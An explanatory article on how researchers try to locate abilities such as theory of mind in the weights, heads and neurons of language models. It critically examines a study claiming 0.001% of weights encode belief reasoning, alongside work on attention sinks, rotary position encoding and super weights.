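# Locating cognitive-like abilities in the parameters of language models

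## What it means to say that an ability sits in a few parameters

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a passage, it computes a score for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. It computes these scores using its parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that are set during training and then stay the same for every input. The intermediate numbers it computes afresh for each input are called activations. Training produces abilities such as arithmetic, grammar and working out what a character in a story believes together in the same set of weights, without anyone writing a separate routine for each. Researchers then have to find out which weights each ability depends on.

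Localisation is the search for the parts of a model that an ability depends on. If there are only a few, an engineer might be able to remove the ability, repair it or copy it into another model by working on those parts alone. But if many other abilities use the same parts, none of this will work without affecting those abilities too.

Neurologists have long asked the same question about brains. People with global aphasia, which usually follows a stroke, lose nearly all language. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) report in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* that some of these people can still solve arithmetic problems, play chess and handle complicated social situations. Together with brain imaging, such cases suggest that people use different parts of the brain for language and for the rest of their thinking. A language model may not be divided in the same way,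 or at all.

### The parts a study can point to

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers in most large models, and sends it through a stack of blocks. Each block computes a result from the vector and adds it to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. As *The Additivity of the Residual Stream* (2026) explains, every attention head and every feed-forward neuron adds a term to this sum, which is why an experimenter can remove one component's term and see how that affects the answer.

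An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At the current token it computes a query, compares it with a key at each token so far, and brings over a weighted mix of values from the tokens that match best. A feed-forward neuron works at a single position. In models of the Llama type, neuron *j* takes the (rescaled) stream vector *x* and computes

*a_j* = SiLU(*g_j* · *x*) × (*u_j* · *x*)

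where *g_j* and *u_j* are two lists of weights and SiLU is a smooth function that stays near zero for strongly negative inputs. The neuron then adds *a_j* × *d_j* to the stream, *d_j* being a third list of weights. So the activation *a_j* varies from sentence to sentence while the direction *d_j* never does.

Some studies examine the output vector of a whole block rather than individual heads or neurons. A unit is one coordinate of that vector. It differs from a head or neuron because its value is a running total that every earlier component may have added to.

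The 8-billion-parameter model in Meta's Llama 3 family is a good example for counting parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 blocks, a stream of 4,096 numbers, and 32 heads and 14,336 neurons in each block. The module listing in *Mini-Sequence Transformer* (2024) shows the three feed-forward matrices, and the configuration in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) gives the size of a head (128) and of the vocabulary (128,256 tokens). The parameter counts can be found by multiplying these dimensions.

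| Part | Number in the model | Weights belonging to each |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 8.03 billion | 1 |
| Feed-forward neuron | 458,752 | 12,288 |
| Block-output unit | 131,072 | none of its own |
| Attention head | 1,024 | about 1.31 million |

The figure for a head includes a quarter of the key and value weights it uses, because four heads share them. The neurons hold about 70% of all the weights, the heads hold about 17%, and nearly all the rest are in the tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into scores.

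"A small part of the model" can mean at least three things. The first is a small set of weights. One claim in the literature is that about 0.001% of a model's weights matter for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want. In this model, that would be about 80,000 weights. They could all fit inside seven neurons, or they could be spread across 80,000 neurons, one weight in each, which is more than a sixth of the model's neurons.

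The claim that an ability uses a small set of active neurons is about activations, not parameters. Even if only 1% of the neurons, around 4,600, affect the answer on any one story, a different 1% may affect it on the next. Over enough stories, most of the network would then be involved, so the ability would be widespread overall despite being sparse on each story.

Finally, a circuit is a set of components and the connections that carry information through them from the words of the question to the answer. A circuit of 20 heads includes only 2% of the heads, but it contains about 26 million weights, more than three hundred times as many as the 0.001% claim allows. Evidence for one of these three claims therefore isn't evidence for the others.

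### Beliefs, photographs and what passing the test proves

Psychologists have tested theory of mind since the 1980s with false-belief tasks, stories in which a character's belief no longer matches the world. The best-known is the Sally–Anne task: Sally puts something down and leaves, Anne moves it, and the question is where Sally will look. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, use stories with the same structure. In one, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives on, planning to come back to it later. Once she is out of sight, Bob, the owner, drives the truck to Juniper Lane. The question is where Alice would go to find it, and the correct answer is Elm Avenue. In a matching true-belief version, she watches Bob move the truck, so the answer is Juniper Lane.

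The false-photograph task has the same structure as the belief story but doesn't involve anyone's beliefs. A photographer takes a picture of the truck on Elm Avenue, and Bob then drives it to Juniper Lane. The question is where the photograph shows the truck, and the answer is again Elm Avenue. If a component matters for the belief story but not for the photograph, that is some evidence that it is about beliefs. If it matters for both, it more likely tracks outdated records. The comparison is imperfect because the photograph is a correct picture of the past, whereas Alice is wrong about the present. The belief question also asks what a person would do, while the photograph question asks only what a picture shows.

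Researchers disagree about what passing theory of mind tasks shows about a model. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) attribute much of the disagreement to some researchers asking whether a model gives the same answers as people, and others asking whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. A lookup table of products, for example, gives the same answers as a person who can multiply but doesn't compute them the same way. Hu and colleagues think the second question is the one worth asking, and localisation research is one way to investigate it.

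One worry is contamination, since versions of the Sally–Anne story are common in training text and a model could pass from memory. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the psychologist Michal Kosinski tried to avoid this by having an assistant who did not know the hypothesis write forty new false-belief tasks. GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-olds do. New wording helps, but a model could still have learned a template for the plot. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) stress in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* that outsiders can't check what closed models were trained on. A company may also train its model on test items the model previously failed, which Hu and colleagues call "training away".

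The other worry is fragility. In one standard story, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the right answer is that Sam expects chocolate. Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn, but models that had passed the original still answered chocolate. Hu and colleagues point to a later experiment in which people also did worse on such altered stories, though not as badly as the models. A reader can also fail the transparent-bag story through a lapse in physical reasoning, by not working out what the bag lets Sam see.

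Simple versions of these tests are much less informative for newer models. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reports that Claude, GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 Mini all got full marks on first-order Sally–Anne stories. The models also had little trouble with five of seven new tasks that the researchers modelled on Ullman's alterations, but nearly all of them failed the other two, and only GPT-5 earned half marks on one. In one of those two, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude answered that Adu would look on the chest, although anyone walking into the room could see that the flower was gone. A separate experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that GPT-5 put close to 100% probability on the place where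 the character believes the object to be, and the true location did not sway it. GPT-4o was erratic on the same task.

Models still make mistakes on harder tests. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a rerun of part of FANToM, a benchmark of conversations that participants leave and rejoin. On the strictest score, which requires every belief question about a scenario to be right, GPT-5.5 reached 67.4 and people reached 87.5; GPT-4 scored 12.3 in 2023. Some of the remaining errors come from doubtful answer keys. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model try to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always succeeded when one or both players knew the other's profession. When neither did, it struggled unless the prompt told it to think about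 what the other player knew. Most of the other thirteen models did poorly when the players' knowledge differed.

Scores drop most steeply on nested beliefs, such as what Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that many such questions in older benchmarks have a shortcut, because if all four people watched the same event, one fact settles every layer. In the paper's own questions, each layer depends on a different event. Answering directly, GPT-6 Sol fell from 92.0% on single beliefs to 32.5% on four layers, and Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 69.5% to 16.0%. With reasoning switched on, four models averaged 60.5% at four layers. People in a small pilot, who could not reread the stories, got about 9% right at four and five layers combined, so a low score here is weak evidence that a system lacks theory of mind.

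Localisation studies need access to a model's weights, so they can seldom use the strongest of these models. They use open models, often small ones, in which the ability is much less reliable. Trott and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models, including Llama 3 8B, on false- and true-belief stories where guessing gives 50% accuracy. Only 14 responded reliably to what the character knew. The average accuracy was 56.4%, and the best models reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. Such a weak ability is hard to locate, because if removing a component lowers a model's accuracy from 56% to 50%, the drop may be noise.

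### Taking parts out and swapping them in

Ablation means removing a component's contribution. The crudest way is to set its activation to zero. But if the activation is never zero in ordinary use, later blocks receive input unlike anything in training and may fail for that reason alone. Replacing the activation with its average over many inputs avoids most of this problem and removes only what was specific to the current input. A third way is to replace the activation with its value on another input.

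Patching uses that last idea more selectively. The experimenter runs the model on a source prompt, records one component's activation, inserts it while the model processes a target prompt, and checks how the answer changes. How to interpret the result depends on how the two prompts differ. In one kind of pair that Sahin and colleagues use, the target story has the truck go from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane while Alice watches, so the answer is Juniper Lane. In the source story, the truck goes from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue and she misses it, so the answer is again Juniper Lane. Patching a head that carries only the words "Juniper Lane" will not change the target answer, but patching one that carries something like "the belief is out of date" should push it towards Elm Avenue, which is not the right answer in either story.

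Their score for a head is a difference of differences between logits, a logit being the raw score that the model gives to a candidate next token:

*s* = (Elm − Juniper, after patching) − (Elm − Juniper, before patching)

In an invented example, Juniper Lane has a logit of 12 and Elm Avenue has a logit of 9 before patching. After patching, the logits are 11 and 10.5. The head's score is (10.5 − 11) − (9 − 12) = 2.5. The model still answers Juniper Lane, so a count of changed answers would have missed the head. A head can therefore have a fairly high score without ever determining the model's answer.

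Neither operation means much without a random control, because removing enough of any network makes it worse at everything. The experimenter should also remove an equal number of randomly chosen components, and repeat this with several random selections. These components should match the original ones in type, depth and how much they write into the residual stream, because removing a component that writes a lot will hurt most tasks. Sahin and colleagues ran two such controls when they pushed 22 heads in the direction that separates outdated beliefs from current ones. The push shifted the balance between the two answers by 20.9 logits more than random pushes of the same strength did. Applying the same pushes to the wrong heads shifted it by no more than 1 logit. So the effect depends on which head gets which push, and a general disturbance in that part of the network can't explain it.

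### What a claim of localisation has to show

Most studies start with a test of necessity, which checks whether removing the components removes the ability. Components can pass this test without being specific to the ability. For example, the table that turns tokens into vectors is necessary for reasoning about beliefs, but also for everything else the model does. A test of specificity therefore adds the requirement that other abilities survive the removal. Components can also fail the necessity test even though they contribute to the ability. If two heads do the same job, removing either one may not impair the ability.

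Testing for sufficiency reverses the experiment. The experimenter keeps the components and disables the rest of the model, or adds the components to a model that lacks the ability, and checks whether the ability appears. Sufficiency is much harder to show because even a complete belief-tracking circuit needs other parts of the model to read the story and put the answer into words. Researchers therefore have to report which other parts they left running.

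The components should also transfer to new datasets. A set chosen with Sally–Anne stories might just respond to baskets and boxes, which only tests on stories with other objects, plots and phrasing can reveal. Finally, the selection should be stable: a second method, a fresh sample of stories or a related model should identify largely similar components. Overlap between two selections should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two random picks of 1% of the neurons in Llama 3 8B will share about 46 neurons, so an overlap of 46 is not evidence of stability.

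A hypothetical example shows how the first two tests work together. A model answers 90% of belief questions and 90% of arithmetic questions correctly. An experimenter selects 100 attention heads that seem to matter for belief and 100 that seem to matter for arithmetic, removes each set separately, and records how many percentage points the model's accuracy drops.

| Heads removed | Loss on belief questions | Loss on arithmetic questions |
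|---|---|---|
| Belief heads | 34 | 3 |
| Arithmetic heads | 2 | 61 |

This pattern, in which each removal hurts its own task and spares the other, is a double dissociation, and it indicates separate components. The first row alone could mean that belief stories are delicate and that any injury to the model shows up there first. The second row rules this out, because such a general injury could not wreck arithmetic and leave belief intact. (The aphasia cases are a dissociation in one direction, with language lost and arithmetic spared.) The larger drop in arithmetic, 61 points against 34, does not show that the arithmetic heads matter more, because arithmetic has further to fall. If the belief questions offer two places to choose from, guessing already gives 50%, so a removal can be expected to lower the belief score by at most 40 points, whereas it could lower the arithmetic score by all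 90.

The result is ambiguous when removing each set of heads also hurts the other task. For example, removing the belief heads might lower scores by 34 points on belief and 55 on arithmetic, while removing the arithmetic heads lowers them by 31 and 61. The two tasks may share components, or the removals may simply have broken the model. These four numbers can't distinguish the two explanations, but other measurements can, such as perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. A shared component is the better explanation if perplexity hardly changes, grammar scores stay the same, and removing 100 random heads lowers scores by only a point or two. If perplexity rises sharply and grammar scores collapse, the damage is general.

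The results are harder to interpret when only one of the two removals has a selective effect. Suppose removing the belief heads lowers the belief score by 34 points and the arithmetic score by 3, as in the first example, but removing the arithmetic heads lowers them by 30 and 61. Belief answers may depend on something the arithmetic heads compute, or removing almost any heads may disrupt performance on the belief stories. Testing on a second belief dataset, one on which the intact model does better, would help to distinguish these explanations.

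Even the clean table shows only that the two sets of heads differ from each other. Arithmetic is an easy comparison because it has so little in common with a story about a taco truck. Suppose the second column held false-photograph questions instead, and removing the "belief" heads lowered scores by 34 points on beliefs and 33 on photographs, with perplexity and grammar intact. The heads would be as necessary for belief questions as before, and removing them would still not affect arithmetic, but their function would be to keep track of outdated records, whether or not a mind holds them.

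## Altering single weights

Wu, Guo and colleagues claimed in an April 2025 preprint, *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, that about 0.001% of a model's weights matter for theory of mind. *npj Artificial Intelligence* published the work that August as *How large language models encode theory-of-mind*. The researchers picked out a tiny set of weights and tested fifteen models on the same belief stories before and after overwriting those weights. Average accuracy fell in fourteen of the fifteen, so the weights are necessary for something, but it is hard to work out what.

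### How the researchers chose the weights

Altering billions of weights one at a time and rerunning the stories would take far too long, so Wu and colleagues estimated each weight's importance with calculus. Suppose each weight *i* moves by a small amount δ*ᵢ*. The model's loss, which is its penalty for giving the right next token a low probability, then changes by about

Δ*L* ≈ Σ *gᵢ* δ*ᵢ* + ½ Σ *Hᵢⱼ* δ*ᵢ* δ*ⱼ*

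Here *gᵢ* is the gradient, the slope of the loss as weight *i* changes, and *H* is the Hessian, a table of curvatures with one entry for every pair of weights. Late in training the slopes are close to zero, which leaves the curvature to decide how much a change hurts. The full table for eight billion weights would have 64 quintillion entries. Wu and colleagues therefore kept only the diagonal, one entry per weight, and estimated it by averaging squared gradients over *n* stories:

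*Hᵢᵢ* ≈ (1/*n*) Σ *gᵢ*²

(Statisticians call this the diagonal of the empirical Fisher information matrix.) Squaring keeps positive and negative gradients from cancelling out. For example, if three stories give weight A gradients of 0.3, −0.3 and 0, and give weight B a gradient of 0.1 each time, A's average gradient is zero, but its average square is 0.06, against 0.01 for B, so A ranks higher. The estimate is approximate, and the gradients may not be near zero on stories the model gets wrong. But the researchers then altered the chosen weights and measured the damage directly, so their findings depend little on the estimate's accuracy. A more serious limitation is that the method can find only weights with large gradients, while some work on moving and retraining parameters attributes reasoning to weights with small ones.

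The stories came from a set the researchers wrote. In one, James puts his car keys in a drawer and goes out for a run, and Linda moves them to the key cabinet. The prompt then continues "James will look for the keys in the", and the gradient comes only from the last token, "drawer". In other versions, James has a true belief about where the keys are.

Wu and colleagues put the top fraction κ of weights in each matrix into a mask. Altering all of these weights damaged the belief answers but also raised perplexity a lot, so they built a second mask from C4, a collection of web text, and removed from the first mask every weight that was also in the second. They then set each weight left in the first mask to the average of the unmasked weights in its matrix.

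In Llama-3-8B, the reported κ is 3.0 × 10⁻⁵, or 0.003%, three times the headline figure. The matrices involved hold 6.98 billion weights, so the first mask contains about 209,000 of them, and fewer remain after the subtraction. For the instruction-tuned version of the same model, κ is only 0.2 × 10⁻⁵, or about 14,000 weights. These shares are very small, but the weights are spread across all 32 blocks because κ applies to each matrix separately. In each block of the base model, the first mask includes about 500 weights from the query matrix, about 130 from the key matrix and about 1,760 from each of the three feed-forward matrices.

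The subtraction can also leave in weights that are not specific to beliefs. A weight that is just inside the top 0.003% for stories and just outside the top 0.003% for web text stays in the mask, although it may matter nearly as much for web text as for stories. Web text also seldom requires a reader to read a short passage and then complete a sentence with one of two places it mentioned, so weights that help with such questions would stay in the mask whether or not the question is about a belief.

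### What happened to the answers

For the test, Wu and colleagues used Michal Kosinski's stories, which come in eight kinds. In two of them, a character is mistaken because a bag has the wrong label or someone has moved an object unseen. In the other six, the character's belief is true because the label is right, the character looks inside the bag, someone tells the character the truth (one version for each plot), the character watches the move, or nothing moves. The preprint gives the eight scores separately, and the table below averages them by whether the character is mistaken.

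| Model | κ (× 10⁻⁵) | All eight kinds | False belief | True belief | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.0 | 61.7 → 49.0 | 57.0 → 26.0 | 63.3 → 56.7 | 6.14 → 7.46 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.2 | 60.8 → 51.7 | 77.8 → 80.0 | 55.2 → 42.3 | 8.30 → 8.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4 | 60.6 → 50.9 | 57.3 → 53.0 | 61.7 → 50.3 | 6.25 → 6.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6 | 64.9 → 47.9 | 72.5 → 35.0 | 62.3 → 52.2 | 7.22 → 8.37 |
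| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.4 | 51.7 → 39.6 | 19.5 → 13.8 | 62.4 → 48.3 | 9.77 → 10.46 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 5.0 | 56.6 → 40.2 | 17.3 → 12.3 | 69.8 → 49.5 | 13.18 → 14.79 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.2 | 50.6 → 42.9 | 45.0 → 36.5 | 52.5 → 45.1 | 7.82 → 7.86 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 1.2 | 60.4 → 51.1 | 42.5 → 37.3 | 66.3 → 55.7 | 11.06 → 11.44 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.0 | 64.7 → 47.8 | 38.8 → 38.8 | 73.3 → 50.8 | 7.14 → 7.70 |
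| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 3.4 | 58.9 → 43.8 | 33.3 → 29.8 | 67.4 → 48.5 | 7.60 → 8.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.0 | 66.9 → 43.4 | 48.8 → 18.8 | 72.9 → 51.7 | 6.85 → 8.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2.6 | 38.3 → 38.1 | 14.5 → 33.8 | 46.2 → 39.6 | 7.46 → 8.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 0.8 | 55.0 → 48.8 | 26.8 → 17.8 | 64.4 → 59.1 | 13.15 → 14.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 2.6 | 50.4 → 42.6 | 21.3 → 18.3 | 60.1 → 50.8 | 25.06 → 28.30 |
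| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 0.4 | 61.8 → 63.4 | 67.3 → 67.8 | 60.0 → 62.0 | 7.77 → 7.67 |

The average score of Llama-3-8B, the preprint's leading example, fell from 61.69 to 49.00. Its perplexity also rose by 21%, which is hard to call marginal, as Wu and colleagues do. In ten of the fourteen models whose accuracy fell, perplexity rose by more than 7%. The three models with the smallest masks are better evidence for Wu and colleagues. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B each lost between 7 and 10 points while their perplexity changed by about 3% at most, so a general loss of fluency doesn't explain their lower scores.

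Llama-3-8B appears to have lost theory of mind, with false-belief accuracy down 31 points and true-belief accuracy down less than 7. Most of the other models show the opposite pattern, with true-belief accuracy falling more. Across all fourteen, false-belief accuracy fell by an average of 8.7 points and true-belief accuracy by 12.7. Accuracy fell by 8.4 points even on stories in which nothing moves, where a reader can answer correctly by remembering where the keys are, without considering what James believes.

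In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the alteration raised the false-belief score on mislabelled bags from 87.5 to 96. But it lowered the score from 41 to 17 on stories where Sam opens the bag and sees the popcorn, and from 89.5 to 66.5 on stories where somebody tells Sam what is inside. The altered model seems to answer with the label more often, whatever Sam has learned, which raises the score when Sam believes the label and lowers it otherwise. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 36 points on mislabelled bags and lost 37 when Sam was told the contents, so its average hardly changed. Llama-3-8B shifted the other way, towards answering with the real contents. A change in which answer a model tends to give can therefore look like a loss of belief reasoning in one model and a gain in another.

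### Was the comparison fair?

Wu and colleagues tried 25 values of κ for each model and reported the one that lowered belief accuracy most. They chose it using the same test scores they report, which exaggerates the effect. If the 25 scores were independent and varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the lowest would usually be about 4 points below the average even if the masks had no effect. The true exaggeration is probably smaller, because masks at neighbouring values of κ share most of their weights and the researchers ran each experiment five times.

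Wu and colleagues tested random masks at the same values of κ. In their single plot of the results, accuracy and perplexity barely changed at any value. Choosing the κ with the largest drop would still give only a small drop, so the search alone can't account for losses of 12 or 17 points.

The random masks are a weak control for another reason. Wu and colleagues found that the weights their method selects are concentrated in a few rows and columns. In Llama-3-8B's query matrices, they occupy roughly 40 of the 4,096. A random mask spreads the same number of changes over the whole matrix, so their effects are much less likely to add up. It also selects mostly ordinary weights, which are already close to the average that replaces them. A better control would replace other weights of similar size in the same rows and columns.

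The most useful control would be a mask made in exactly the same way from a different task. The researchers could compute gradients on false-photograph stories, subtract the C4 mask, search over κ and then test on belief. If that mask did as much damage as the belief mask, the case for weights specific to belief would be weak. The preprint reports no such comparison, but its other tests suggest how one might turn out.

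One of those tests asked the models to repeat a passage of 2 to 100 tokens word for word. Most of the models that lost accuracy did worse on this test after they were altered, especially on longer passages. Wu and colleagues describe this as a failure of "contextual localization", the ability to keep track of where things are in the text. But they score the share of the passage's tokens that appear anywhere in the output, so a model that returned every token in scrambled order would get full marks. The altered models scored lower because they left out more of the passage's tokens.

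Most models also did worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Wu and colleagues note that scores fell sharply in subjects including business ethics and moral scenarios, but fell less or even improved in global facts and high-school mathematics. They take this as a sign that the weights matter for social judgement. But with 57 subjects, some scores will fall furthest by chance, and scores also dropped sharply in logical fallacies, which has little to do with other minds. Elsewhere in the preprint, Wu and colleagues suggest that the weights may be closer to short-term memory, which fits the copying test better.

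### From rotating vectors to attention sinks

Wu and colleagues go on to propose how so few weights could do so much. Their explanation starts with how a transformer represents word order. When an attention head compares a query with a key, the plain comparison takes no account of how far apart the two tokens are. Rotary position encoding, or RoPE, fixes this by rotating both vectors before the comparison. It splits a head's 128 coordinates into 64 pairs, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and turns the arrow through an angle that grows with the token's position *p*:

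angle = *p* × *b*^(−2*m*/128)

Here *m* numbers the pairs from 0 to 63, and *b* is a fixed constant, 50,000 in Wu and colleagues' formula. Since the query and the key both turn, their comparison depends only on the distance between the tokens. Pair 0 turns about 57 degrees per token, while the last pair takes about 265,000 tokens to make one full turn.

In models with RoPE, a few of the slower pairs have much larger activations than the rest. Wu and colleagues call these the dominant frequencies and found that the weights they selected cluster around these frequencies. In block 2 of Llama-3-8B, for instance, both the large activations and the selected query weights are near pairs 39 and 40. Altering the weights therefore disturbs the dominant frequencies, and the researchers conclude that this damages the model's ability to track token positions.

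This step has two problems. By the paper's own formula, pairs 39 and 40 turn only about 7 degrees over a 100-token story, so they can carry very little information about a word's position. The selection method would also produce this clustering for almost any task. The gradient of a query weight is proportional to the key's activation at the matching coordinate, so weights that feed a coordinate with large keys get large gradients, whatever the text is about.

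*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes how heads direct much of their attention to the first token of the text, even when it means nothing. This token is often just a marker for the beginning. A head's attention weights have to add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to fetch puts its attention on the first token, whose value vector adds little. Researchers call that token an attention sink. When Gu and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters with a form of attention whose weights need not sum to one, no sinks appeared. They also found that in Llama-3-8B the first token's key is short, but it attracts attention because its direction is closer to that of the queries than the directions of other keys are.

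That makes the angle between the query and the first key important, and Wu and colleagues measured it at positions where the sink had shifted. RoPE barely changed the average angle, from 66.35 to 66.46 degrees, but the altered weights moved it to 69.22 degrees. The researchers say this weakens the sink and sends attention to irrelevant tokens such as commas, which leads to wrong answers. In block 10, more than 30% of the sinks shifted, though the researchers counted any change in attention above 0.01 as a shift.

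Their averages also allow a rough check on which keys matter. An attention score is the length of the query times the length of the key times the cosine of the angle between them, divided by the square root of the head size. With a head size of 128, the alteration lowers the first token's score from 1.93 to 1.56 and raises a typical other token's score from −3.05 to −2.27. The first token's attention weight therefore falls from about 145 times that of a typical other token to about 46 times. Multiplying averages gives only approximate scores, but about two-thirds of that change comes from the other tokens' keys. These turned by only 1.6 degrees, but they are more than five times as long as the first token's key. The alteration therefore probably disturbs more than the first token's key.

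None of this shows that the shifted sinks caused the wrong answers. One could test this by patching the first token's original keys back into the altered model and checking whether its answers to the belief questions recover. Without that experiment, the same damage may have caused both the shifted sinks and the wrong answers independently.

Later work on sinks also makes RoPE look less central. The first token can attend only to itself, because tokens in this type of model cannot attend to later ones. Its attention output is therefore its own value vector, unmixed. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) argue in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* that this lack of mixing produces the sink. They fed Llama-3.2-3B sequences of one repeated token, which have identical value vectors and so leave nothing to mix, and sinks appeared at the positions where the vectors remained identical. A model does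 not seem to need RoPE to have a sink, though RoPE may still affect how strong the sink is.

Wu and colleagues' own evidence for the role of RoPE comes from Jamba-1.5-Mini, which doesn't use it. No value of κ lowered Jamba's accuracy on the belief stories, and larger masks raised it. Its activations have no dominant frequencies either. But this is only one model, and it differs from the others in much more than position encoding. Much of its processing runs through Mamba layers, which carry a running summary of the text forward and don't compare tokens in pairs. Isolating the effect of RoPE would require two models that differ only in whether they use it. Jamba's selected weights, too, are crowded into a few rows and columns, so this crowding doesn't predict whether altering the weights will do any harm.

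### Damage to reading the prompt

Another explanation is that the selected weights help a model use any information in its prompt, not only information about beliefs. In *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) disturbed the same part of the network by changing its activations instead of its weights. While the model read the prompt, they replaced the largest coordinate in each head's query and key vectors with an average value.

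In Llama-3-8B, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 76.9% to 4.0%. The model had always been able to find a passkey hidden in filler text, and now it almost never could. Its accuracy at judging whether a reviewer liked a film fell from 95.4% to 11.0%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model must often have stopped giving usable answers. Accuracy fell much less on questions about facts learned in training, such as whether a city is in a given country, where it went from 99.4% to 88.2%. Replacing the smallest coordinates instead made almost no difference, but this is a weak control, since replacing a small coordinate removes little.

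This intervention affects every head and is far more destructive than changing a few hundred weights per matrix. But the pattern resembles Wu and colleagues' results. The models get worse at copying a passage and at answering questions from a story, while their memory for facts declines less. A belief story is also a passage that a model has to read and use. On this account, a model would need the selected weights in theory of mind tests because it needs them to use the story, much as a person needs good eyesight to take a written test.

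### How the claim grew

The preprint calls the weights "ToM-sensitive" and states in its abstract that altering them also harms language understanding. Later descriptions make stronger claims. In *Sparsity and Scaling*, the slides of a talk, Wu writes that extremely sparse patterns encode the ability and warns that compressing a model could wipe out its "social circuits". *Mind Readers* (2025), a press release from Stevens Institute of Technology, describes the weights as "a small, specialized set of internal connections" that handles social reasoning. Digital Watch's *Language models mimic human belief reasoning* calls them a specialised circuit. Petrova (2025), in *Social reasoning in AI traced to an extremely small set of parameters*, writes that the ability "originates from" them, but also reports that the models got worse at other things.

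The copying and MMLU results contradict the word "specialised". "Originates" implies sufficiency, which nobody tested, and the researchers didn't trace a circuit.

In the press release, Zhaozhuo Xu, one of the researchers, also hopes that models could save energy by activating only the parameters used for a given task. The experiment doesn't support that, because the other 99.997% of the weights in Llama-3-8B were active throughout. The warning about compression is better supported. If changing a few weights does outsized harm, an engineer compressing a model should leave them unchanged, whether or not they are specific to social reasoning.

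### One weight that ruins a model

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight in Llama-7B to zero. Average accuracy on seven standard tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. Removing the 7,000 largest other weights, some larger than this one, lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. Yu and colleagues call such a weight a super weight. Most of the models they examined have no more than three, and none has more than six.

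They also worked out part of how the super weight acts. It is one of the weights through which an early feed-forward neuron writes to the residual stream. The neuron's activation is already large, and the super weight multiplies it into an enormous value at a single coordinate. That value stays in the stream through all the remaining blocks, and its size is the same whatever the prompt. Setting the weight to zero shrinks this value by 75%, and the model then puts far more probability on punctuation and words such as "the". Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact Llama-7B predicted "cold" with 81.4% probability; without the weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

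When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the enormous value by hand, the model recovered about 42% of its lost accuracy. Losing the value therefore explains a good part of the damage, but the weight must also matter in some other way.

Llama-3-8B, the main example for the theory of mind claim, also has super weights. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set three of them to zero. Perplexity became too large to compute, and accuracy on a four-choice science test fell from 80.8% to 25.1%, which is what guessing would give. Three weights are about 70,000 times fewer than the 209,000 in the first mask for this model. Anyone who removed those three and tested only false-belief stories would find the ability gone, and could announce that theory of mind depends on three weights. Nobody would accept that, because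 the model can no longer do anything else either. The small number of weights in Wu and colleagues' mask is no better as evidence that they are specialised. (The same goes for larger components, since every task can depend on the same few attention heads.)

The super weights and the theory of mind weights may act on the same mechanism. Enormous activations tend to occur at the tokens that serve as attention sinks, and *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes these activations as behaving much like a constant that the model adds to every input. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that removing the first block's feed-forward output at the first token in Llama-3-8B prevents the enormous activation, and no sink forms in any block. If disturbing the sinks slightly lowers accuracy on stories somewhat, and abolishing them lowers it much more, the two studies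 may have measured different amounts of the same damage. The first mask, which raised perplexity sharply before the subtraction, could have included super weights. The final mask for Llama-3-8B almost certainly did not, since it raised perplexity only to 7.46.

It is less clear how widespread super weights are. Subramanian and colleagues also zeroed the largest weights in five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, and this had no effect. They conclude that super weights aren't universal. But Yu and colleagues find super weights by looking for spikes in the activations, and they stress that these needn't be the largest weights. The null result shows that size is a poor guide, but it leaves open whether a search for spikes would find super weights in the five models.

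Importance is also a poor guide to which weights to retrain, because the whole network has adjusted to the important ones. Subramanian and colleagues retrained only the top 100 to 8,192 weights in their ranking by size in OLMo-1B, a small open model, and froze everything else. Accuracy on the science test fell from about 61% to about 25%. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers raised accuracy to 64%, though they ran that control only once.

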